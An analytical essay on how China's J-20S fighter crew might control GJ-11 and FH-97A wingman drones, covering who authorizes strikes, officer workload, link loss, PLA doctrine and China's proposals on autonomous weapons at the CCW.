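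### Sharing a drone with its ground crew

Suppose a J-20S and a GJ-11 are looking for the mobile radar on the coast, with Shi's crew in their cabin several hundred kilometres away. The J-20S's rear-seat officer could be an additional controller, take over from the crew, or only be allowed to ask them for a strike.

As an additional controller, the officer would send the drone some commands while the cabin crew sent others. The officer might move the search area when the radar drives off, and the crew would keep flying the drone and watching its picture. The air force would then need a rule for conflicting orders. If either side could approve a launch alone, one side's mistake would be enough to hit the airport. If both had to approve, each could catch the other's mistake, but jamming either link would prevent the attack. Letting either side cancel a launch would be simplest.

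If the officer in the J-20S takes over from the cabin crew, the handover comes after the crew has handled take-off and the flight to the coast. The officer then has the launch button and can authorize the strike, unless headquarters reserves that decision. The drone no longer depends on a long-distance link, but one person must do the work of a whole crew. Permission to fire also becomes harder to trace. A commander might approve an attack while the cabin crew is watching one transmitter, but the drone might be following another by the time the officer takes control. The officer might then treat the old approval as covering the new target.

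An officer who can only request strikes has the least authority. The J-20S finds the radar and the officer sends the radar's position to the ground cabin, where the crew checks it with the drone's sensor and launches if a commander agrees. The officer would influence which target the drone attacks but would not authorize the strike. The officer would also have to ask the crew to call off an attack, unless they had agreed to treat any "stop" from the fighter as binding. This arrangement keeps more people involved in each shot, but it is slow and fails if the link to the ground is lost.

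The PLA's public demonstrations are closest to the arrangement in which the fighter's crew requests strikes. The crew in the ground cabin launched the GJ-11's weapon, a controller told the J-20 pilot where the drone was, and the ground-control vehicles in the satellite image from Wuhu suggest a similar arrangement there. The decisions to attack also came from the ground in the 2023 exercises. Commentators' predictions are closer to the other two arrangements. Zhang refers to "command", Fu Qianshao describes instructions from the pilot, and Wei Dongxu said in 2022 that the back-seater would order attacks. All three give the fighter's crew more than a right to request strikes, though most of their wording would also fit an order that passes through the cabin.

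A rear-seat officer is unlikely to replace the cabin crew altogether, because the missions are too long. Shi said that her crew's sessions usually last more than six hours and sometimes last days. A fighter can't stay with a drone for that long without repeated refuelling, so an officer who took over would control the drone only for the attack and then hand it back.

The arrangement could also change in flight. The officer might request strikes while the cabin's link works and take control of the weapon when jamming cuts the link. The people on the ground would then be unable to approve or stop a launch.

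## A 2021 command simulator and how many drones one officer can supervise

An officer who takes over a drone from its ground crew would need software to do much of that crew's work. In 2021 the 28th Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), a state-owned electronics conglomerate, showed such software in a loyal-wingman simulator. The simulator is evidence that Chinese engineers were trying out this software, but not that the J-20S carries it.

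### Who sent the decoy?

The software first assesses the enemy's intention, then generates tactical options and sends them to the pilot and the drone. In the demonstration, it sent a drone to draw fire away from the crewed jet.

In the earlier coastal example, this might begin when the mobile radar switches from scanning the sky to tracking the J-20S. The software classifies that as preparation to launch a missile. It might then suggest turning away, jamming the radar or sending a drone towards it as a decoy.

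The sequence doesn't establish whether the pilot chose the decoy or the system acted alone. Sending the pilot options suggests that the pilot was meant to choose, but the drone received them too, and could have either waited for that choice or started on the best-ranked option at once. In their 2000 scale of automation, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens put software that offers options well below software that acts unless a person vetoes it in time. The simulator could belong at either level.

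Even if the system did act alone, sending a decoy is much easier to leave to software than a strike. A mistake may mean losing a drone, but nobody has to decide whether the transmitter belongs to an airport. If the pilot did choose, he or she chose after the software had already inferred the enemy's intent. A pilot could therefore pick the best of three responses to a missile launch without checking whether anyone was about to launch one.

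### Fuzzy trees and reinforcement learning

Chinese researchers have tried several ways of turning a confused air battle into a recommendation, including fuzzy logic. While an ordinary rule might call a radar "close" at 50 kilometres and "not close" at 51, a fuzzy rule gives it a degree of closeness, such as 0.7, and combines that with how threatening its signal looks. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *基于模糊推理的无人战斗机视距空战机动决策*, used fuzzy rules to turn a vague picture of a dogfight into definite weights for choosing a combat drone's manoeuvres.

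The number of rules grows quickly with the number of inputs. With five inputs, each low, medium or high, a complete set has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 rules. A fuzzy tree splits the problem into small steps that feed into one another. Four steps with two inputs each need only 4 × 9 = 36 rules. In a "genetic" fuzzy tree, a program creates many versions of the settings, tests them and combines the best ones, roughly as breeding does. *Air Combat Decision Based on Genetic Fuzzy Tree*, by Xue, Zhou and Ran, tests one in a simulated silent attack by two cooperating aircraft.

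In reinforcement learning, software plays many simulated fights, receives a score for each and gradually uses the moves that led to higher scores more often. Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *面向有人/无人机协同打击的智能决策方法研究*, applied this method to a strike by a crewed aircraft and loyal wingmen. They listed the drones' poor autonomy and slow reactions among the difficulties.

If the scoring gives a large reward for the crewed jet's survival and only a small penalty for a lost drone, the software will probably learn to use drones as bait. Whoever set those numbers, perhaps years before the flight, may then have more influence on the decision to use a drone this way than the pilot who approves it.

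An officer can question a recommendation more easily if the reason for it is visible. A small set of fuzzy rules is fairly readable, but the result of reinforcement learning usually isn't. In *Application of self-play reinforcement learning and explainable decision tree*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of them at CETC, used both techniques for air combat. In self-play, the software trains against copies of itself. A decision tree lays out a choice as a series of simple questions, which a person can follow if there is time to read them.

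### Seconds per decision

Zhang Xuefeng argued for a second crew member because somebody has to process the data and direct the drones. That officer would partly replace ground crews. Some drones still need two or more operators to control one aircraft and its payload, according to *有人/无人机智能协同* (Lü, Ran and colleagues, 2024), a review of crewed-uncrewed teaming. Two of its four authors work at a CETC academy. For those drones, putting one rear-seat officer in charge of three would reduce the staffing from at least six people to one.

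A calculation with illustrative numbers, not taken from any test, shows how quickly the time runs out. Suppose each drone needs one decision a minute. The rear-seat officer can give the drones 40 seconds of each minute and spends the rest on the J-20S's own sensors, jamming and radio. A pilot flying alone can spare only 10 seconds.

| Drones | Rear-seat officer, seconds per decision | Lone pilot, seconds per decision |
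|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 |
| 3 | about 13 | about 3 |
| 6 | about 7 | under 2 |

The second seat is worth having because it quadruples the time available for each decision. But supervising six drones instead of one divides that time by six, so an officer with six drones has two-thirds as much time per decision as a lone pilot with one.

If it takes 15 seconds to look at a drone's picture and judge whether a transmitter is the radar or the airport, the officer can comfortably handle one drone but falls slightly behind with three. With six, the officer can properly check fewer than half the cases. Real decisions would also bunch together, because all the drones may detect the radar when it switches on. The officer also needs a moment to remember what each drone was doing.

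The software could make the drones wait their turn, which is dangerous near air defences. It could also pass on only what it rates as important, recommend an answer for the officer to approve, or decide by itself. An officer who approves a recommendation every seven seconds is formally in the loop but may be agreeing to nearly everything. Command by intervention would spare the officer the routine approvals, but the officer would still have to pay attention to spot one bad decision among six drones.

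So the second seat may not settle who controls the strike. An air force can use the extra time to have a person check each target more carefully or to send more drones, and it could choose differently from one mission to the next with the same aircraft. The American figure of six drones for one F-22 pilot also leaves this open, since telling six drones where to fly is much less work than approving six attacks.

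Lü and colleagues describe a design by Roth, Schulte and others that resembles the J-20S's division of labour. A pilot manages the crewed aircraft's navigation and communications, while a commander plans the mission for that aircraft and a group of drones. Software assists both, shifting between low and high autonomy depending on their workload.

Presumably the software takes on more when the people are busiest, which is also when they are likely to face a strike decision. The officer might then choose every task during a quiet approach and only supervise ten minutes later, even though no one had given a new order. The design covers system management and mission planning, so an air force could exclude weapons release from it. The review also describes an older design for a single-seat cockpit, in which one software unit helps the pilot decide and another, on each drone, carries out the tasks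 it receives.

### Centralized and hierarchical command

PLA researchers also warn that commanding many uncrewed systems at once may cause chaos and that an enemy may jam the datalinks, according to the China Aerospace Studies Institute's summary of their writing. How serious each problem is depends on how the drones receive their orders.

Under centralized command, the officer or the J-20S's software gives each drone its own task. This makes it easy to tell who assigned each target, but every report and order has to pass through one aircraft.

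In hierarchical command, the officer gives the job to a lead drone, which divides it among the others. The officer then communicates with one drone instead of six, but no longer chooses which drone attacks and may see only what the lead drone passes on. The lead drone could still send a single request for permission before any drone fires, so a person can authorize strikes even when the lead drone assigns the targets. If the defenders shoot down the lead drone, another has to replace it, and somebody must have decided beforehand whether any permission to attack transfers to the replacement.

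Lü and colleagues describe a range of arrangements that begins with full centralization. In the middle, the crewed aircraft helps the drones decide. At the far end there is no centre, and the drones make their own decisions and work with the crewed aircraft as equals.

Each way of assigning tasks has drawbacks, according to another review, *Manned/unmanned aerial vehicle cooperative combat system* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023). The best centralized calculations give good results for the group as a whole but cannot properly represent a large, changing battle. Distributed methods, in which the drones might bid for tasks as in an auction, are faster and cope better with failures, but Zhang, Li and colleagues thought current drones lacked the intelligence and computing power to use them well. Hybrid methods combine the advantages of both but need a very reliable datalink, which PLA researchers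 doubt they will have.

In "pinning control", a mathematical method that the CETC-linked review compares to leading an ox by the nose, each aircraft responds to its neighbours, but only some receive commands from outside the group. If the aircraft are suitably connected, the rest follow. This can keep a formation together with little effort from the officer. But it is much easier for aircraft to agree on speed and direction than on whether a signal comes from a radar, and a mistake by the lead aircraft could spread to the others in the same way.

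Zhang and colleagues also list five levels of coordination. At the first, the crewed aircraft and the drone exchange data through a ground station. At the second, the crew receives the drone's data directly. The crew controls the drone's payload at the third level, its flight at the fourth, and its launch and recovery at the fifth. Judging by what the PLA has made public, the 2023 exercises with J-16s required only the first level.

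Payload control comes before flight control on this scale. A payload can be a camera or a weapon, so a rear-seat officer could conceivably operate a drone's weapon while people on the ground still flew it. The drones also become more autonomous as the levels rise, until at the top they learn and organize swarms on their own. The scale doesn't cover who gives permission to fire, so a crew could reach the top level and still need a general's approval for each shot.

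### When the link fails

In 2025, Harvey and Ditter of CNA, an American research organisation, reported that PLA-affiliated experts doubt whether the space-based communications and datalinks that drone swarms rely on will survive in wartime. The experts also write that smoke, terrain and dummy targets can fool a drone's sensors, and that China's autonomous systems may respond badly to unfamiliar situations. Many of them see a crewed fighter as the remedy, because a human might recognise a dummy that fools the sensors.

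It can do so only if the picture reaches the cockpit. A nearby fighter doesn't need a satellite link to the drones, but it still needs some link. Its crew may also not want to transmit, because, as Lü and colleagues point out, a crewed aircraft on a stealthy mission has to stay silent to avoid detection. A narrow radio beam would reduce the risk, but the drones might sometimes be on their own even without jamming, because their commander is staying silent.

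The same review describes a method that keeps a group of vehicles coordinated over a network with a bandwidth of one bit, a single yes or no. A cancel order could in principle be almost as small, although it would need protection against forgery. A usable picture of a transmitter and the buildings around it needs far more data. Under partial jamming, the officer might therefore still be able to cancel an attack but no longer see enough to judge whether to do so.

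If the link fails completely, the drone can only follow instructions it already has. The simplest is to turn back, perhaps after circling for a while to try to reconnect. This protects the airport but lets the defenders defeat the attack with a jammer. Jarrod Kallberg, who managed work on battle-management software at BAE Systems, told Stone in *Comms down?* that American crews often have to "scrub the mission" because they depend so heavily on communications.

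A drone that loses its link could also carry on with everything except the attack. According to Fan, Liu and Cao's *“带刀侍卫”来了* (2022), the FH-97A was meant to approach air defences with reconnaissance and jamming equipment and help a fighter break through. A drone could keep jamming without a link and without deciding to strike anyone. Roles that need the link would stop. DefenseMirror's *China Unveils FH-97A Multipurpose Loyal Wingman Drone* describes one, in which the drone flies ahead and sends back targeting data so that the fighter can shoot sooner.

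The most difficult instruction is to attack a target that somebody approved before the link failed. If the drone is ten seconds from releasing its weapon and still has the same radar in view, the attack differs little from an ordinary approved strike, except that nobody can cancel it. After ten minutes, the radar may have moved and a similar signal may be coming from somewhere else. The approval would need a time limit and a precise description of the target, and the drone would need to detect when what it saw no longer matched that description.

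No designer, state media report or commentator quoted on the J-20's wingmen has specified which of these rules applies to the drones. Lü and colleagues treat the loss of communications as an open problem and say there is very little research on handling unexpected events in crewed-uncrewed teaming. They ask how to make sure the mission is completed when communications fail. That wording suggests the drones should carry on, but it doesn't mention weapons, and the mission could be reconnaissance. The FH-97A advertisement is slightly more informative. In its autonomous mode, the drone needs no help after a person authorizes an attack, so it could finish the attack without a link. But the advertisement doesn't specify whether the authorization still holds once contact is lost.

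## Military writing and official policy on the human decision to strike

A designer can build a drone that waits for permission to fire, but the armed forces decide whether to use it that way and who gives permission. Public PLA writing on how people should command drones bears on that choice, as do Chinese diplomats' statements to other governments about which autonomous weapons they would agree to ban. The diplomats speak for the state, but the military authors know more about how a unit would fight with wingmen.

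### A drone that waits for a person

In its April 2025 report, the China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI) found that PLA writing divides drone operations into three categories, which roughly correspond to having a human in, on or outside the loop. In the first, a person controls the drone throughout. In the second, the drone acts on preset instructions, but a human has to intervene for it to strike. In the third, the drone carries out the whole mission by itself.

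That intermediate arrangement would suit a J-20S. Each of the three drones would follow its instructions as it flew along a coast searching for the mobile radar, so the rear-seat officer would not have to steer them, but a person would still decide whether to attack.

The arrangement that CASI describes is also stricter than the usual version of a human on the loop, in which the attack goes ahead unless the officer objects. Here the drone holds fire until someone approves the strike. If the officer is distracted, wounded or cut off by jamming, the attack therefore goes ahead under the usual version but not under this one. The human is on the loop while the drone flies and searches, but in the loop for weapon release. A reader who assumes that "on the loop" in a translated Chinese article means the usual version may underestimate how much control the author wants humans to keep.

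The category leaves open what the human must do and which human must do it. Intervening could mean looking at one transmitter and approving an attack on it, or telling all three drones to attack whatever they have found. The human could be the rear-seat officer, a member of a drone crew in a cabin on the ground, or a general at headquarters.

### Command by intervention

PLA writers use the term "command by intervention" for letting drones act on their own while a human steps in when needed. This can require fewer decisions from the officer than approving every shot. Suppose the three drones find four transmitters that seem to match the radar, but one is at the civilian airport. If the officer has to approve every shot, the drones send four requests, and a careful officer approves three and refuses one. If the drones may attack unless somebody stops them, the officer only has to act once,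 to stop the strike on the airport.

That is much less work, but it leaves less of a record. An investigator could examine an officer's answers to four requests for approval. But if the officer intervened in only one of four attacks, the investigator could not tell from the officer's silence about the other three whether the officer had checked them and was satisfied, or was busy jamming something and never looked.

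The phrase "when needed" is vague in this definition. One commander might decide that every weapon release needs a person's approval, so the drones would fly and search by themselves but wait before firing, as in CASI's intermediate category. Another might want a person to step in only when something has gone wrong. Both could call their approach command by intervention. If a Chinese author writes that a fighter's crew will command drones this way, the reader still doesn't know whether the drones would fire or wait if the crew gave no order.

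According to CNA's summary of their work, some Chinese authors argue that command systems must present information in a form people can easily understand, whether the human is in the loop or on it. They expect three-dimensional displays and virtual reality to replace flat screens, and speech, and eventually brain-machine interfaces, to replace typed commands. Speech would help an officer whose hands are busy with the radar. A clear display matters most when the drones act without approval, because the officer then has to notice any mistake on the screen.

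### What the most authoritative texts leave out

CASI also found that the most authoritative PLA texts do not cover autonomy. The three categories therefore come from less authoritative texts, and an officer who ignored them would not necessarily be breaking a rule.

The omission could mean that the PLA has not decided how much to leave to the machine, that it has decided but keeps the rules secret, or that its senior texts are slow to cover new equipment. The first explanation has some support. In the introduction to CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter, 2025), David Finkelstein writes that Chinese military experts agree on the importance of uncrewed systems but are still debating which weapons and doctrine to fight with. But a particular unit could still have secret rules while the debate continues in journals.

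The United States has had a public directive on autonomy in weapons since 2012, which Yang Wei cited in his article on future fighters. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't require a person to approve every shot, but it does give outsiders a standard to debate.

Chinese industrial policy is more explicit than the doctrine, and it favours autonomy. Ditter notes that the five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 called for "intelligentized" weapons (weapons that use artificial intelligence). A Communist Party news service explained that future wars would be "uncrewed and intelligent". These statements set development goals for manufacturers but include no rules on when a drone commanded from a J-20S may fire.

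### Chai Shan's wingmen and swarms

In a September 2025 article in a PLA newspaper, Chai Shan went further than the industrial plans. Chai described loyal wingmen carrying out "limited autonomous combat" under the command of a crewed aircraft, but expected later drone swarms to choose their own targets.

"Limited" could mean that the crew restricts the area in which a drone may fight, the types of target it may attack or the time it has. It could also mean that the drone may dodge missiles and jam radars by itself but may not release a bomb. In that last case, a person would authorize every strike. In the others, the drone could attack without approval within those limits.

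If the later swarms will differ from the earlier wingmen by choosing their own targets, the wingmen presumably receive theirs from someone else. That fits the state television report of November 2026, in which the rear-seat officer indicates targets and assigns tasks. Chai's distinction is weaker evidence about who authorizes strikes, because a swarm that chooses its own targets could still need a person's approval to fire, and a wingman that receives a target from the crew might fire without further approval.

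The article is a signed newspaper piece, not an order. Its forecast about swarms should carry less weight than the description of wingmen, because the forecast concerns equipment the PLA may not yet have.

Like Chai, the Chinese writers whom Ditter surveyed expect swarms, describing a shift from large single drones to networks of smaller, at least partly autonomous ones. In a test reported in 2020, CETC, the conglomerate behind the 2021 wingman simulator, used a vehicle that could launch 48 fixed-wing drones at a time, and launched others from a helicopter. According to the Chinese report on the test, the drones changed formation, watched the ground and carried out precision strikes. In May 2021, state television covered a CETC launcher for up to 200 drones.

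State television interviewed Wang Mingliang, then a senior colonel and professor at the Air Force Command College, about the larger launcher. He called the test a very important step towards a "true swarm". Five years later he described the rear-seat officer assigning tasks to other aircraft. One officer could plausibly do that for three drones. But at 15 seconds per target, as in the earlier illustration, checking one target for each of 200 drones would take 50 minutes. For a swarm that size, somebody would have to authorize the attack as a whole or let the software decide.

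### China's five characteristics

China's diplomats have described which autonomous weapons they would forbid, mainly in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The fullest statement is the *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which China's delegation submitted to a group of government experts in Geneva. It proposed that states ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones.

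An unacceptable weapon has five basic characteristics. To see how they apply to a J-20S, suppose one of its drone wingmen carries guided bombs and a description of the coastal radar's signal. The drone attacks any signal source that matches the description unless the rear-seat officer cancels the attack, so nobody approves the individual strike.

| Characteristic | What China means by it | The wingman |
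|---|---|---|
| Lethality | A sufficient lethal payload, and the means to use it | Yes, because it carries bombs |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Probably not, because the officer supervises and can redirect it |
| Impossibility of termination | No way to end the operation once it has started | No, as long as a cancel order can reach the drone |
| Indiscriminate killing | The device kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, because it looks for one kind of signal |
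| Evolution | The device learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No, if its software stays fixed during the flight |

China proposed a ban on weapons with "all of the five characteristics". This wingman clearly has only one of them, and the officer's ability to recall it is enough to keep it outside the proposed ban. Whether the officer looks at the transmitter would make little difference to whether the ban covered the drone.

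Several of the definitions are hard to meet. Autonomy requires the absence of a human during the "entire process", so a drone that chose and attacked its target alone might not count as autonomous if someone in the cockpit had ordered a single change of course. A drone that mistakes an airport for a radar has not attacked "regardless of" its target. Software that learned to fight in simulations would not count as evolving unless it kept learning after take-off and gained abilities beyond what people expected.

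With no officer overseeing it, a drone that leaves with its instructions and no radio has three of the five characteristics: it is lethal, no human controls it during the task, and no one can recall it or terminate the attack. It remains outside the proposed ban because it still looks for a particular signal and doesn't learn.

China describes acceptable weapons as always under human control and says that people must be able to suspend them "at any time". A drone without a radio fails that test, as does one whose link the enemy has jammed, at least for a while. The drones most likely to worry a critic are therefore neither banned nor acceptable under China's two categories. The paper says the characteristics of a banned weapon are "not limited to" the five it lists, but this may not close the gap. If a banned weapon must have every characteristic on the list, adding a sixth makes the ban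 narrower.

### Stopping a strike and approving one

China's requirement for acceptable weapons covers calling off the attack more directly than the other five decisions in a strike. It doesn't mention a person approving each release. "Under human control" could include approval, but China explains the phrase by listing qualities such as reliability and the ability to suspend the weapon, and a supervisor who can only cancel an attack could provide those.

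The stronger argument for approval comes from another part of the same requirement, under which acceptable weapons must comply with three principles of the law of war. Distinction means telling military targets from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to avoid that harm.

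A drone that matches radar signals might meet the requirement of distinction fairly well on an empty coast. Proportionality is harder, because the signal doesn't show whether the radar is parked beside a hospital. Either a person must make that judgment for the whole search area before take-off, or a person or software must make it when the drone finds the radar. Judging before take-off works less well the farther the radar can move. The law therefore gives the PLA a reason to have the officer look at each target, although the working paper does not explicitly require this.

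China also argued that autonomy matters only where a weapon uses it to kill. The paper divides the "killing chain" into observation, orientation, decision and action, the same steps as the combat loop Yang Wei discussed. China opposed general restrictions, arguing that autonomy in some of these steps need not cause indiscriminate harm. It gave reconnaissance drones as an example of autonomy outside the chain.

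But observation is the first step on China's own list, and a wingman that scouts for a J-20S can easily be part of an attack. If it misclassifies the airport's transmitter and passes on the position, the fighter may fire the missile. The scout would fall outside the proposed ban because it carries no lethal payload, even if its software's mistake led to the strike.

### Is the definition too narrow?

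By 2018, China had used the same five features to define lethal autonomous weapons, a definition that *China's position on autonomous weapons* calls "somewhat narrow". By 2022, the features defined only unacceptable autonomous weapons, and China had added a second group that needed regulation. A drone with fewer than five of the features could now fall into that second group instead of being left out entirely.

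Other delegations had doubts. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* on the 2022 session describes the characteristics as a "package". Canada asked about the emphasis on lethality, which could allow autonomous weapons that are not meant to kill. For a J-20S, these could include a drone that jams radars or disables equipment.

Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that the ban would miss many systems China is developing because it covers only weapons that meet all five criteria. Some of these systems could still fail to tell civilians from combatants or behave unpredictably in a cluttered area. Mako thinks the Chinese position fits human-on-the-loop supervision better than a requirement for a person to approve every targeting decision.

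He also worries about who would be held responsible for a strike on the airport. If a person approved it, investigators would know whom to question first. If the drone chose the target and the officer failed to stop it, the officer could blame the software, the programmer could blame the instructions, and the commander who wrote the instructions could blame the officer.

A narrow ban is reasonable partly because the CCW works by consensus, so a ban that any major military power refuses to accept will fail. China's model was the protocol on blinding lasers, which bans a specific, widely disliked weapon but does not ban other military lasers. A broad ban on autonomy might also prohibit defensive systems that have to shoot down missiles faster than a person can react. China asked delegates to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones, and weapons aimed at equipment from those aimed at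 people, though equipment such as a radar usually has a crew.

Few commanders would want the weapons covered by the proposed ban, which kill regardless of target, can't be stopped and develop in unexpected ways. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, whether or not the weapon is autonomous. Most of the protection would therefore have to come from regulating the acceptable weapons, and China wanted each country to decide on "specific measures" for those according to its own situation. It did ask for "necessary human-machine interaction" and thorough training, but it did not define what was necessary.

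Those national measures are mostly not public. As Mako points out, China is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges it to review the legality of new weapons, but it reveals very little about its reviews. The obligation also covers new methods of warfare, so it could apply to directing an armed drone from a fighter's back seat even if lawyers had already approved both aircraft. Such a review would probably have to consider who approves a strike, but China, like other major powers, has little incentive to publish the answer.

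### "Final decision-making power"

China has not tightened its definition since 2022. According to Mako, it kept the five-part test through the 2025 expert sessions, and in October 2025 it again supported negotiating a binding agreement only "when the conditions are mature". States would first have to agree on what to regulate. On 6 November 2025, 156 states voted in a UN committee for a resolution urging the experts to finish their work on the elements of an agreement. China abstained, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

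China's *Working paper* (2025), dated three weeks later, called the CCW the most appropriate forum for the subject and asked for "substantive progress as soon as possible" and a balance between military needs and humanitarian concerns. It did not repeat the five characteristics, but much of the paper was about landmines, so the omission is not evidence that China had dropped the characteristics.

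The most demanding language came from Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, who told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that countries should be cautious about military artificial intelligence and ensure that humans always hold "final decision-making power" (最终决策权). China's official military website carried the report by the state news agency Xinhua, *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026).

Fu Cong was speaking about military artificial intelligence in general, and Xinhua's summary doesn't tie the final decision to a particular weapon or moment. In ordinary speech, the person with the final decision on a strike is the one who approves or rejects it, which requires more than the ability to suspend a drone. But an officer who can cancel an attack also has the last word in a sense, even if the officer never cancels one. A general who authorizes strikes on every radar in an area has arguably made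 the last human decision too.

A drone that waits for a person's approval before each strike, as in CASI's intermediate category, would satisfy any of these readings. Chai's future swarms would satisfy the strict reading only if a person still approved the targets they chose. Under the looser readings, the swarms could choose and attack targets without approval and still be consistent with what China's diplomats have said.

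### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what the experts should do next. In October, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had proposed negotiating a treaty, with a draft ready by 2028 and fifteen days of talks in each of the next two years (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

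After an all-night session, the UN conference on autonomous weapons in Geneva agreed early on 21 November that states would "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, without committing to a binding one. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), summarising a Guardian report, attributes the weaker result to Russian objections. The states have two years to propose rules, which could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

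All 128 parties had to accept the decision, so China did not block it. The outcome suits China's stated position fairly well because the talks stay in its preferred forum, every member keeps a veto, and states can argue about definitions before anyone accepts a legal duty. That doesn't show that China worked for the weaker wording.

The conference's president said that the next stage would establish which weapons the law of war requires states to prohibit and which they may regulate instead, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik. China's 2022 paper uses the same two categories, so the argument will mostly be about where to draw the line between them. In September 2025, 39 states had called for negotiations based on a draft that would prohibit, among other things, weapons without human control appropriate to the context, Mako reports. Under that test, states would have to decide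 whether a busy rear-seat officer with a cancel button has enough control over a drone attacking near an airport. China's five-part test would leave the drone outside the ban whether or not the officer's control was sufficient.
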